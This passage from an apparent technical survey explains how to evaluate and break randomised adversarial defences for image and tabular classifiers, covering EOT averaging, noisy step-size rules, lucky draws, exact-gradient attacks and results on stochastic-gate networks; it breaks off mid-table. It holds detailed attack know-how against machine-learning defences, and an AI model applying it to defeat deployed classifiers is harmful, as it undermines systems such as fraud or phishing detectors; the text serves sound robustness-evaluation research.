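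In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues reran attacks on five published random defences, using only one gradient per step and adjusting the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of inputs. Four of the five used fewer gradients in total than the original attacks with EOT, and the fifth used about the same number.

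A result from optimisation theory helps to explain this. As Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, note, the error of gradient descent with noisy gradients after $T$ steps is of order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma_g$ bounds the standard deviation of the gradient noise. Without noise, doubling the number of steps halves the error. When noise dominates, halving the error takes four times as many steps. Averaging $K$ gradients divides $\sigma_g$ by $\sqrt{K}$, which turns the second term into $\sigma_g/\sqrt{KT}$. What matters then is the total number of gradients, $KT$, and it makes little difference whether the attacker spends them on more steps or on more samples per step.

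The theory assumes a smooth function with a single peak, and a neural network's loss is not one. When Gao and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to images, the split between steps and samples per step did affect the attack's success rate. An attack with 100 steps and 10 samples per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one sample each.

Momentum is another way to average across steps. It adds a fraction of the previous steps to the current one, so random errors partly cancel. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) combined momentum with EOT. The combined attack was stronger against two randomised defences than momentum alone or Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

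### Searches that compare scores

Many query attacks repeatedly change the input, query the model, and keep each change that lowers the score for the correct class. On a deterministic model, one query per candidate is enough to tell which of two inputs is better for the attack, but random masks add noise to every score.

Suppose two candidates have true scores of 0.62 and 0.61, and the masks add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each query. If the attacker queries each candidate once, the difference between the two measured scores has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.071$, about seven times the true difference. The attacker then ranks the candidates correctly with probability $\Phi(0.01/0.071)$, or about 56%, which is only slightly better than chance.

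Averaging helps here too, but slowly. To be right 95% of the time, the attacker needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.05}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 136$$

queries for each candidate, or 272 for a comparison that would take 2 on a deterministic model. The cost grows with the square of the precision, so a difference of 0.005 would need about 540 queries per candidate. A search tends to meet such small differences late, when most of the easy improvements have gone.

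An attacker doesn't have to get every comparison right, though. Suppose each proposed change is equally likely to improve or worsen the attack by 0.01. With single noisy queries, the search accepts 56% of the good changes and 44% of the bad ones. It still moves in the right direction, at about 11% of the speed of a search without noise.

Attacks in standard toolkits need changes to handle this randomness. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores. For random models, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, modified it to average 20 predictions before accepting a change, and cut it to 1,000 iterations because averaging takes longer. In the example above, averaging 20 queries per candidate would raise the share of correct rankings from 56% to 74%. They also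 dropped FAB, another AutoAttack component. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so the adversarial examples it finds lie very close to the decision boundary, where a slight change in the model can make them fail.

### Noise and adaptive step sizes

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced, starts with large steps and makes them smaller when the attack stops improving. It checks progress at set points during the run, and halves the step size in either of two cases:

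- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the input with the highest loss so far. The conditions that trigger halving reasonably suggest that the steps are too large when the model is deterministic, but noise in a random model can trigger them while the attack is still making progress.

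If, as before, every step raises the true loss by 0.01 and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the measured loss rises on only 56% of steps. Auto-PGD's threshold is 75%, so it will usually halve a step size that was working. To reach 75%, each step would have to raise the true loss by about 0.048, almost one standard deviation of the noise. Halving also makes the next check harder to pass, because if the smaller steps raise the true loss by only 0.005 each, the measured loss rises on 53% of them.

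With 100 iterations, the checks come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If an attack fails the first four, its step size falls from twice the perturbation budget at the start to an eighth of the budget by iteration 70. It may then stop far short of the best perturbation it could have found.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a random image defence on which AutoAttack did badly. They plotted the loss for inputs around a test image and found many tall spikes. Freezing the randomness made the loss surface much smoother, and averaging over many draws removed most of the spikes. Ordinary PGD with 500 steps and no averaging reduced accuracy to 54%, while AutoAttack left it at 62%. The researchers think the larger number of steps helped PGD overcome the noise.

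The difference can be much larger. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked DiffPure and a similar defence called ADP. AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy and ADP with 59.5%, while PGD with 200 steps and 20 samples per step left them with 46.8% and 33.5%. Neither comparison isolates the step-size rule, because the attacks differed in other ways, including the criterion for a successful attack.

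### Lucky draws

A search that keeps the best score it has seen tends to keep one inflated by noise. Suppose an attacker tries 100 equally good perturbations, with one query each and the same noise of 0.05. The best of the 100 will look about 0.125 better than it is. If the attacker then finds a perturbation that is truly better by 0.01, a single query has only about a 1% chance of beating the inflated score, so the search gets stuck on an input that is no better than the other 99. Auto-PGD has the same weakness, because it returns to the input with the highest measured loss.

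A fresh mask can also change the predicted label, which can mislead a search. Suppose the model misclassifies each of 100 perturbed inputs for 5% of masks. An attack that tries each input once has a 99% chance of finding at least one error. Many attacks stop at the first error to save time, so they would report success with an input that the model classifies correctly 95% of the time.

This can bias the result in either direction. If the evaluator counts that single error as a successful attack, the model looks less robust than it is on average. If the evaluator tests the saved input again with fresh masks, the input usually fails, and the model looks robust because the attack stopped before finding an input that causes errors more reliably.

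Sitawarin and colleagues measured both versions for AutoAttack on a defence that applies random transformations to images. Accuracy was 77% when they counted every image the model got wrong at least once during the attack as an error, and 85% when they retested the saved images with fresh randomness. Even the lower figure overstated the defence's robustness, because a basic attack with EOT had already reduced average accuracy to 71%.

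Liu and colleagues traced the problem to AutoAttack's code, which accepted an adversarial example after a single wrong prediction, even in the version meant for random models. They changed it to test each candidate 20 times and keep the one the model classified correctly least often. The table gives accuracy for three purification defences under an L-infinity budget.

| Defence | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, 20 tests per candidate | PGD with EOT |
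|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.1% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| DDPM version | 57.8% | 46.9% | 48.6% |
| DDIM version | 50.2% | 40.6% | 44.7% |

After the correction, AutoAttack did about as well as PGD with EOT, or better, so lucky draws seem to explain most of the gap on these three models. AutoAttack still used Auto-PGD's step-size rule, but this version averages 20 gradients per step, which should also make the rule less sensitive to noise.

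An attacker can address this by measuring each candidate many times before accepting it. *Stochastic Security* (2020) sets the standard that an attacker should take enough samples to approximate the model's average prediction before declaring success. This adds computation to the attack, but only for candidates that already look promising.

### The adversarial examples are still there

These failures all affect the attacker's search for adversarial examples, but the examples can still exist, as they do in the linear model. Suppose the model approves an application when the sum of 100 standardised features is positive, and an applicant has a value of 0.2 for each. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 can lower every feature to −0.1. Without gates, the sum falls from 20 to −10 and the model rejects the application. With random gates, the same perturbation makes the sum negative under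 every mask that leaves at least one gate open, because each open gate contributes −0.1.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested how much real defences depend on randomness by fixing the random seed, so that the noise was the same for every prediction. For two of the three defences they studied, robust accuracy barely changed at the settings that mattered. The third, DiffPure, scored 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised its score to 83%, and with three patterns it did as well as with fresh noise.

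The researchers conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from its deterministic noise removal. The remaining 21 points might be real protection, but the attack was AutoAttack's version of Auto-PGD, which noise can disrupt as described above. Surprisingly, two or three patterns were enough, even though an attacker could easily average over so few.

### Where the linear example stops being a guide

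In a neural network, features interact, so closing one feature's gate can reverse the effect of another feature. In the linear model, a closed gate can only hide its own feature. For example, suppose the score is $u_1(2u_2 - 1)$, with $x_2 = 1$ and a second gate that is open 60% of the time. Raising the first feature raises the score when the second gate is open and lowers it when that gate is closed. Of the gradients that reach the first feature, 40% therefore have the wrong sign, and the attacker has to average about 65 of them to get the sign right 95% of the time. In the linear model, one nonzero gradient is enough. The cosines in the first table therefore probably overstate how well the attacker does when features interact strongly.

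A linear model also has the same gradient everywhere, so a good estimate at one input holds for every other input, whereas a network's gradient varies with the input. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out that EOT improves the estimate at the current input but gives no information about the gradient nearby. Even with a perfect average, PGD can end at a poor local peak, as it can on a deterministic network.

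Most importantly, a network, unlike the linear model, may have no single perturbation that works well under every mask. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EOT as a transfer attack, built on an average of many models and tested on one. For a purification defence, the EOT gradient had a correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for the noise drawn at test time. In the linear model, the corresponding cosine is $\sqrt{p}$, or 0.71 for gates that are open half the time, and the mismatch is harmless because the gradients never conflict.

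Liu and colleagues measured this effect on a purification defence. Accuracy was 47% against an attacker who averaged ten gradients per step, and 17% against one who knew the exact noise in advance. Adversarial examples existed for most images under any given draw of the noise, but the attacker could not find perturbations that worked reliably across draws. In another test, a perturbation made by averaging the attack direction over 128 known noise settings raised the loss much less than one made for a single setting. They take this as evidence that no direction is effective for all noise. However, the test used a one-step attack, and an attack with more steps might find a perturbation that works better across settings.

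Resampled gates probably behave more like the linear model than these defences do. A purification model can add noise at each of hundreds of steps, while a gate multiplies each feature once. After training, most gates are fully open or fully closed on most draws, so two masks usually agree on most features, and a perturbation that works under one has a good chance of working under the other. That chance is lower if many gate means are still near the middle of the range, or if the prediction depends on interactions between features whose gates often change.

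## How to test a randomly masked model

An evaluator can test whether one perturbation works under most masks by attacking the same network several times and handling the randomness differently each time. If robust accuracy is high only while the masks keep changing, either the model is protected because the attacker doesn't know the mask, or the attack is too weak to handle the noise. Stronger attacks help distinguish these explanations. All the steps below use the same test inputs, and all except step 5 use the same budget.

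1. Measure ordinary accuracy, then attack the network with the noise off.
2. Freeze one random mask and use it for both the attack and the scoring. Repeat with several masks.
3. Go back to fresh masks and attack with EOT. Raise the number of samples per step, $K$, and the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling.
4. Run query attacks and transfer attacks. None of them should beat the white-box attack.
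5. Raise the budget to a level where robust accuracy should reach zero, and check that it does.
6. Score the final perturbed inputs on masks that the attack never used, and report the mean error and the number of draws.

A standard network with fixed gates has no noise to freeze or average, so it doesn't need steps 2 and 3. The full list of steps also suits defences that hide parts of an image. For example, *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) randomly masks a portion of each image to make the network less sensitive to small changes.

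### Noise off, then one frozen mask

With the noise off, the evaluator runs PGD with many steps and restarts on a deterministic network. If the network still resists the attack, the noise doesn't explain the result, and the evaluator should examine the closed gates, the handling of constraints and the rest of the network. If robust accuracy drops to near zero without the noise but stays high with it, the noise explains the score, but possibly only by weakening the attack.

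A frozen mask adds information because the noisy model rarely uses exactly the mask that the noise-off version has. Freezing picks a mask that the model could really draw, and lets the attacker know it. That attacker can always do at least as well as one who must commit to a perturbation before the draw:

$$\max_{x'} \Pr_m\left[f(x' \odot m) \ne y\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_m\left[\max_{x'} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x' \odot m) \ne y\right]\right]$$

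Both maxima are over perturbations within the budget. On the left, one perturbation must work for all masks, and on the right the attacker chooses a new one for each mask. The difference between the two sides is the most that hiding the mask can add to robust accuracy. If the true robust accuracy is 5% with known masks and 60% with fresh ones, hiding the mask adds 55 points. But a measured 60% is only an upper bound on the true value, so a gap that large is a reason to try stronger attacks before attributing it to the random masking.

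The evaluator should also test the frozen-mask perturbations on fresh masks. If most of the perturbations still work, the attack has succeeded without EOT, and adding EOT can raise its success rate only a little.

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how to read the first three steps together.

| Noise off | Frozen mask | Fresh masks, EOT | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7% | The noise gives almost no protection |
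| 5% | 5% | 50%, still falling as K rises | The attack is not finished |
| 5% | 5% | 50%, flat as K and steps rise | Hiding the mask may help, if steps 4 to 6 agree |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | The robustness, or the masking of gradients, lies elsewhere in the network |

### Raising K and the number of steps

Stochastic activation pruning, a defence from 2018, was first evaluated without averaging gradients over the random draws. It works much like resampled gates inside the network, setting some activations to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scaling up the rest. Its designers tested it only with attacks that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step over many steps, and fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, fell to 9% at an L-infinity budget of 0.015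 and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times it was run, accuracy at the larger budget was below 10%.

A second defence from that year enlarges each 299-pixel-wide image to a random size and pads it with zeros at a random position until it is 331 pixels wide. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers attacked a small fixed set of these patterns, and the classifier still got 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly right. They dismissed an attack over more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, again under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

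The designers' mistake was using a fixed set of patterns, because a perturbation tuned to a few patterns can overfit to them and fail on a new one. The same would happen with gates, so an EOT attack should draw $K$ new masks at each step instead of reusing a stored set.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) introduces and tests SAFER, a defence for image classifiers that keep updating themselves while in use. SAFER makes four randomly altered copies of each image, discards the version that agrees least with the others, and pools the remaining predictions. In the main tests, the attacker builds perturbations on a separate model and transfers them to the classifier. On a set of paintings, the classifier kept about 73% accuracy against transferred PGD with SAFER and 5% without it. SAFER's score was the same when AutoAttack replaced PGD.

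The supplement describes an attack on SAFER itself. Accuracy fell to 13% to 18% with one sample per step and to 6% to 7% with eight. The unprotected classifier's accuracy was 1% to 2%. Most of the drop therefore came from attacking the defended model directly, and averaging over eight samples removed roughly another ten points. A stronger transfer attack had not revealed this weakness. Koziak and Guo call the finding "a genuine negative result" and limit their claims to transfer attacks.

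To decide when to stop, an evaluator can double $K$ and, separately, double the number of steps. If neither lowers robust accuracy by more than the measurement error, the attack has probably levelled off. With 1,000 test inputs and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, though comparing the two attacks on the same inputs can detect smaller changes. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain beyond 100 samples per step on the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence, so $K = 100$ is a sensible upper limit for a first sweep, but masks that conflict more strongly could need a larger $K$.

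Such a sweep is practical for tabular models. Attacking 1,000 inputs with 1,000 steps per input and 100 samples per step takes 100 million gradients, or 10,000 batches of 10,000, which a small network can process quickly on one graphics card.

### When averaging is not enough

EOT removes the random error in a gradient, but it can't correct a gradient that is wrong on average. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, show that this matters for purification defences. An exact gradient has to pass back through every random purification step, and storing them all takes so much memory that earlier evaluators often used approximations. Du and colleagues instead recompute the steps during the backward pass, which roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant.

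They attacked three purification defences on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Both attacks in the table averaged 20 gradients per step, and the scores use predictions averaged over 50 draws.

| Defence | Accuracy, approximate gradient | Accuracy, exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, continuous | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Diffusion model, discrete | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based model | 49.8% | 6.1% |

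An evaluator who used only the approximate gradient could have raised $K$ indefinitely without finding most of these adversarial examples. The energy-based defence's published robust accuracy was 54.9%, close to the figure in the middle column, although Du and colleagues attacked a version retrained with smoother activation functions.

Resampled gates avoid this problem because each gate only multiplies its feature by a number that does not depend on the input. Ordinary backpropagation gives the exact gradient for each mask. Clipping, however, makes an input-dependent gate flat below 0 and above 1, so its gradient there is zero even when a larger change to the input would open a closed gate. The evaluator can run the network normally but treat the gate as unclipped during the backward pass. This is an instance of what Athalye and colleagues call backward pass differentiable approximation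 (BPDA). The middle column above relies on the same approximation, so the evaluator should run this attack in addition to the exact-gradient attack and keep the more successful result for each input.

Randomness can also distract testers from a fault in a deterministic part of the model. Ensemble Everything Everywhere classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and uses a rule called CrossMax to combine the predictions of several layers. Zhang and colleagues built up their attack on it in stages, using 100 test images per dataset and perturbations of at most 8/255.

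| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more samples and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, removing CrossMax lowered accuracy by 21 points, and adding EOT lowered it by another 5. Each stage's apparent contribution depends on the order of the stages, and the last row includes extra averaging. Even so, an attack that dealt only with the noise would have missed much of the weakness. In a tabular model, the equivalent of CrossMax might be rounding values or converting them to categories before the network sees them.

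Finding such faults takes persistence. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, even though the original papers reported attempts at adaptive attacks, and found that no single strategy would have been enough to break them all.

### Query attacks and transfer attacks

A white-box attacker can use gradients and can also run any query or transfer attack, so if one of those other attacks finds more adversarial examples than the gradient attack, the gradient attack is too weak. Athalye and colleagues list this among the signs of gradient masking. Two others are a single-step attack that outperforms an iterative one, and a random search of 100,000 or more points that finds adversarial examples where PGD found none.

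This warning sign appeared in the original paper on thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under the designers' white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues then built a better white-box attack that reduced accuracy to 30%. The transfer result had revealed a problem, but it still overstated the model's robustness by 37 points.

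The easiest way to get transfer examples for a network with resampled gates is to attack the same network with the noise off. A separately trained network without gates is also worth trying, because a fault in the gate code can't affect its gradients. Query attacks should average the model's scores over several masks before comparing inputs.

This test matters for the Stochastic-Gated Partially Binarized Network, the early defence most similar to stochastic gates. *Learning Adaptive Weight Masking for Adversarial Examples* (Trappenberg, Traynor and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. A small convolutional network learns the probability that each weight in the main network's filters is on, and a random draw then turns the weight on or off. These gates mask weights instead of input features, and their probabilities depend on the image.

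*Learning Stochastic Weight Masking to Resist Adversarial Attacks* (Kubo, 2019) compares this network with several related designs under white-box and black-box attacks. Kubo reports that strong regularisation, including random binarised networks, reduced overfitting and helped against attacks. However, the thesis abstract doesn't mention averaging over masks, and without it a white-box score for this design is weak evidence of robustness.

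Binarisation, which restricts weights to two values, can also mask gradients without any randomness. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) tested binarised image classifiers with 20 steps of PGD. The classifiers had high accuracy under the white-box attack, but low or merely comparable accuracy when the same attack was generated on a full-precision network trained on the same data. A network with both random gates and binary weights could therefore look robust for two reasons, and EOT would address only the randomness.

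The evaluator should combine the results of several attacks input by input. Suppose one attack breaks inputs 1 to 50 out of 100 and another breaks inputs 41 to 90. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use either one leaves only 10%. With a random model, the evaluator keeps the perturbation with the highest average error for each input, averaging over enough random masks that no single mask determines the choice.

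### Raising the budget

With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the input with a real example from another class, so any reasonable classifier should fail. When features run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget is unlimited at 1, and an L2 budget is unlimited at the square root of the number of features, which is 10 for 100 features. If robust accuracy is still well above zero at that budget, the attack is broken.

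This rule needs a small correction for resampled gates, because a random model may misclassify even a genuine example under some masks. If the model recognises a typical good loan as good under 97% of masks, an unlimited attack on a bad loan should reach at least 97% error, but perhaps not 100%. The evaluator should also lift the constraints on the attack for this check, because features that the attacker can't change may legitimately keep accuracy above zero.

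Robust accuracy should never rise as the budget grows from normal to unlimited, because every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. A rise means that the attack's search was less effective at the larger budget. Starting each attack from the best perturbation found at the previous budget prevents this.

Passing this check is weak evidence, because an attack can succeed when allowed large changes and still miss adversarial examples that need only small ones. Unbounded attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere turned blank images into recognisable pictures of the target class, which suggested that the model's gradients were sound. Yet AutoAttack missed most of the adversarial examples at 8/255.

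A more direct test of the attack is to plant adversarial examples for it to find. In the method Zhang and colleagues used, the evaluator replaces the network's final layer and retrains it so that every test input has a known adversarial example within the budget. The evaluator then runs the attack on this altered model, and any failure is due to the attack. The attack from the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed this test only 60% of the time. For a gated network, the noise should stay on during the test so that the attack faces the same randomness as on the unaltered model, and the planted examples should work under nearly all masks.

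### Scoring on fresh masks

The attack should save its final perturbed inputs to a file, and a separate script should score them. Zhang and colleagues recommend this after an error in the first version of their evaluation. Their attack had several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so some perturbations were ten times larger than the limit. A script that loads the original inputs and checks every distance would catch this error. For tabular data, it can also check the constraints.

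The evaluator should attack every test input, including those the model misclassified beforehand. The model may classify such an input correctly when a new random mask is drawn, so the evaluator can't count it as an error without attacking it.

The number of mask draws needed depends on the number of inputs. If the model is wrong half the time on every perturbed input, one draw for each of 1,000 inputs gives a standard error of 1.6 points from the masks alone, and 50 draws per input reduce it to 0.2. Results on small test sets are much noisier. Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 images, and robust accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one draw per image and from 55% to 58% with 50.

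Drawing more masks reduces only the error that comes from the masks. A robust accuracy of 11% on 100 test images still has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, because another 100 images would give a different result.

Scoring on fresh draws also shows when lucky draws have made an attack look too strong. DiffAttack, an earlier attack, was reported to reduce the accuracy of the continuous diffusion defence to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues ran its code and scored the saved images on 50 fresh draws, accuracy was 61.6%. Their own exact-gradient attack, scored the same way, reduced accuracy to 42.8%.

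The scoring rule has to match how the model will run. Du and colleagues average the outputs of 50 draws and score the averaged prediction, which suits a system that decides the same way. Averaging makes the outcomes of borderline cases less random. If a perturbed input fools the model on 60% of draws, a majority vote over 51 draws is wrong about 93% of the time, but if it fools the model on 40% of draws, the vote is wrong only about 7% of the time. A lender that runs the model once per application needs the mean error over single draws, which is 60% in the first case and 40% in the second.

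A useful result therefore includes the attack and the scoring rule along with the score, so that others can try to lower that score. For example, a paper might report, "Robust accuracy is 42% at an L2 budget of 0.5 against a white-box attacker using 1,000 steps and 100 masks per step, as the mean over 100 fresh masks for each of 1,000 inputs."

### Why training with noise reduces its protection

Stochastic gates add noise throughout training, so the network learns to predict well even when features are missing or partly masked. Gao and colleagues give a reason to think this training removes much of the protection the noise could offer later. They call a model invariant to its randomness if it gives the same prediction for every random draw. An attacker can ignore the random step in a fully invariant model.

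The paper's simplest example has one Gaussian feature, with a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The best classifier checks whether the feature is above 0. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1, which both shifts and blurs the data. Retraining then moves the threshold from 0 to 1 to correct for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws cancels the remaining randomness. The table applies the paper's formulas to noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attack budget of 0.5.

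| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

By the measure Gao and colleagues use, shown in the last column, noise makes the classifier more robust, retraining removes part of the gain, and voting removes the rest. In the middle column, however, the noisy classifiers get fewer answers right under attack than the one without noise. They seem more robust only because they already made many mistakes before the attack. A benchmark that scores only the inputs a model got right before the attack can therefore favour noisy models, so an evaluator should ask for accuracy over all inputs.

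Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off in image classifiers. They attacked a network defended by up to six random transformations of each image, then fine-tuned the network on transformed images and attacked it again. Fine-tuning brought ordinary accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. When the defence was strong Gaussian noise, targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, almost never worked on the original network but worked much more often after fine-tuning.

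A trained stochastic gate network corresponds to the retrained classifier in this comparison. Leaving the noise on will probably add little robustness, because the network has already learned to tolerate it during training. Gao and colleagues studied images and a one-feature example, so the size of the effect in gated tabular networks is uncertain. Gate training also optimizes average performance over masks, which is a weaker requirement than full invariance to them.

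An evaluator can measure how invariant a network is to random masking by running each clean input through it under many masks and counting how often the predicted label changes. If the label almost never changes, an attack designed for deterministic models is likely to work well. It is also useful to repeat the count on adversarially perturbed inputs, because a network whose predictions are stable on clean inputs but vary on adversarial ones would avoid the trade-off. Gao and colleagues suggest this as one goal for future defences.

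### What a claim about cost must show

Defenders sometimes reply that EOT works but takes too much computation. Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *MOAT*, which defends vision transformers that save computation by dropping unimportant parts of an image. The attacks try to make the model do more computation without changing the label. MOAT randomly resizes each image, smooths it and applies JPEG compression. On one model, the attack undid 60.6% of the savings without MOAT and 7.5% with it.

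Goyal and colleagues write that an attacker who knows about the random resizing would need EOT, "significantly increasing attack cost and generation time". They also argue that JPEG's rounding makes gradients less reliable. But they report no adaptive attack, so they don't measure how much more computation one would need or how well it would work.

Athalye and colleagues broke the 2018 version of random resizing, for which a full attack was supposedly impossible, using 1,000 steps of 30 samples, or 30,000 gradients per image. Gao and colleagues later broke it with 200. An estimate of the required computation based on the first attack would have been 150 times too high. Defenders therefore need to report how many gradients the most efficient attack they can find uses, after tuning the step size and the number of steps with one sample per step ($K=1$).

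Evaluators also need to compare the computation an attack requires with what an attacker has available. The MOAT evaluation used 500 attack steps against a model that takes about 4.5 billion operations per image. If a gradient takes three times as much computation as a prediction, an attack with 30 samples per step would take about 200 trillion operations per image. A graphics card that sustains 20 trillion operations per second would finish in about ten seconds. A real attack might need more samples or more steps, but a hundred times as much computation would still take less than 20 minutes per image.

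The comparison should also include the accuracy the defender loses. MOAT lowered the same model's accuracy on clean images from 83.5% to 76.5%. Adding more randomness would make the attacker average over more draws, but Goyal and colleagues avoid it because it would reduce accuracy further. Gate noise involves the same compromise, and it creates even less work for an attacker who has the weights, because computing gradients for a small tabular network takes little compute.

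## What attacks on tabular models with stochastic gates have shown

On loan, phishing and intensive-care data, networks with stochastic gates have kept more accuracy under attack than any other conventional model in the same tests. The loan result is the most convincing, because several different attacks stop lowering accuracy at about the same level. The phishing result is less convincing, because longer attacks kept finding new adversarial examples. All the results come from one research group, and most come from the same few trained networks.

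### The three attacks

Simonetto and colleagues built the main attack, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), by running a gradient attack and then a genetic search. The gradient attack, CAPGD, is a version of PGD for tables. It tries to raise

$$L'(x) = L(f(x), y) - \sum_{\omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x, \omega)$$

where each $\omega$ is one of the dataset's constraints. The penalty is 0 when the constraint holds and grows as the input moves further from satisfying it. If a hostname cannot be longer than its web address, for example, a 30-character hostname in a 25-character address would have a penalty of 5. CAPGD works as follows:

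1. Start from the original input, and in a second run from a random point within the budget.
2. Step in the direction that raises $L'$, return to the budget if the step has left it, and mix in part of the previous step as momentum.
3. Repair any feature that a formula determines. If one feature must be the sum of two others, recalculate it.
4. At set points, halve the step size if progress has stalled, using the same rule as Auto-PGD.
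5. Stop after ten steps and keep the input with the highest $L'$.

CAPGD's adaptive step size matters a great deal. Its predecessor, CPGD, starts with a step of a tenth of the budget and, in a ten-step run, makes each step ten times smaller than the last. If every gradient has unit length, as is usual with an L2 budget, the steps add up to only about a ninth of the budget. CPGD did not change the accuracy of any of the five networks on the loan data. One of them, RLN, stayed at 68.3% under CPGD but fell to 0.2% under CAPGD.

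The genetic search, MOEVA, needs only the model's outputs. It keeps a population of altered inputs, combines and mutates them, and favours those that lower the score of the correct class, stay close to the original and break few constraints. By default it runs for 100 generations of 100 new candidates each, or about 10,000 per input.

CAA runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the inputs where CAPGD fails. This saves time on weak models. On the loan data, CAA took 10 seconds against RLN, where CAPGD had already succeeded on almost every input, and 57 seconds against the gated network.

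### Scores at the standard budget

Simonetto and colleagues attacked five kinds of network on four datasets with an L2 budget of 0.5. URL contains web addresses, some used for phishing; LCLD contains loans; WIDS contains records of intensive-care patients; and CTU contains network traffic, a small part of it from botnets. The table shows accuracy on the attacked class before and after CAA, where STG is the gated network.

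| Model | URL | LCLD | WIDS | CTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 93.3 → 58.0 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 77.6 → 63.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| VIME | 92.5 → 49.5 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 95.1 → 40.8 |
| RLN | 94.4 → 10.8 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 97.8 → 94.0 |
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 8.9 | 69.5 → 7.9 | 75.5 → 45.9 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 11.0 | 67.4 → 0.4 | 79.7 → 5.3 | 96.1 → 0.0 |

The gated network's lead is very large only on LCLD, the loan dataset. On other datasets, models without gates can get similar scores. VIME comes within 9 points of it on URL, RLN comes within 3 on WIDS, and TabTransformer matches it on CTU.

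Djilani and colleagues repeated the attack on three of these datasets and added two tree-based models, random forests and XGBoost. The gated network again had the highest robust accuracy of the seven conventional models, at 52.6% on LCLD, 56.9% on URL and 63.6% on WIDS. The next best models were random forests on LCLD (27.5%) and URL (48.3%), and RLN on WIDS (60.9%).

This confirms the attack results but doesn't show that another gated network would do as well, because Djilani and colleagues reused networks trained for an earlier benchmark. The error margins in these studies come from running the attack with different random seeds, so they don't measure how much robustness varies with retraining or the choice of penalty $\lambda$.

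The published scores suggest that the gates were fixed during the attacks. In one test, Simonetto and colleagues removed CAPGD's random starting point, which left the attack itself with no randomness. The gated network's score then had a standard deviation of 0.0 across five seeds on all four datasets. Drawing new masks would almost certainly have made some of those scores vary, unless every run reused the same noise. Neither study reports the noise level $\sigma$, the number of open gates or any averaging over masks.

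### Gradients against search

EOT would not have helped if the gates were fixed, but misleading gradients can also weaken an attack on a deterministic model. Comparing CAPGD with MOEVA can help reveal this, because MOEVA, which uses only the model's outputs, should not beat CAPGD, which uses gradients.

| Dataset | Model | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
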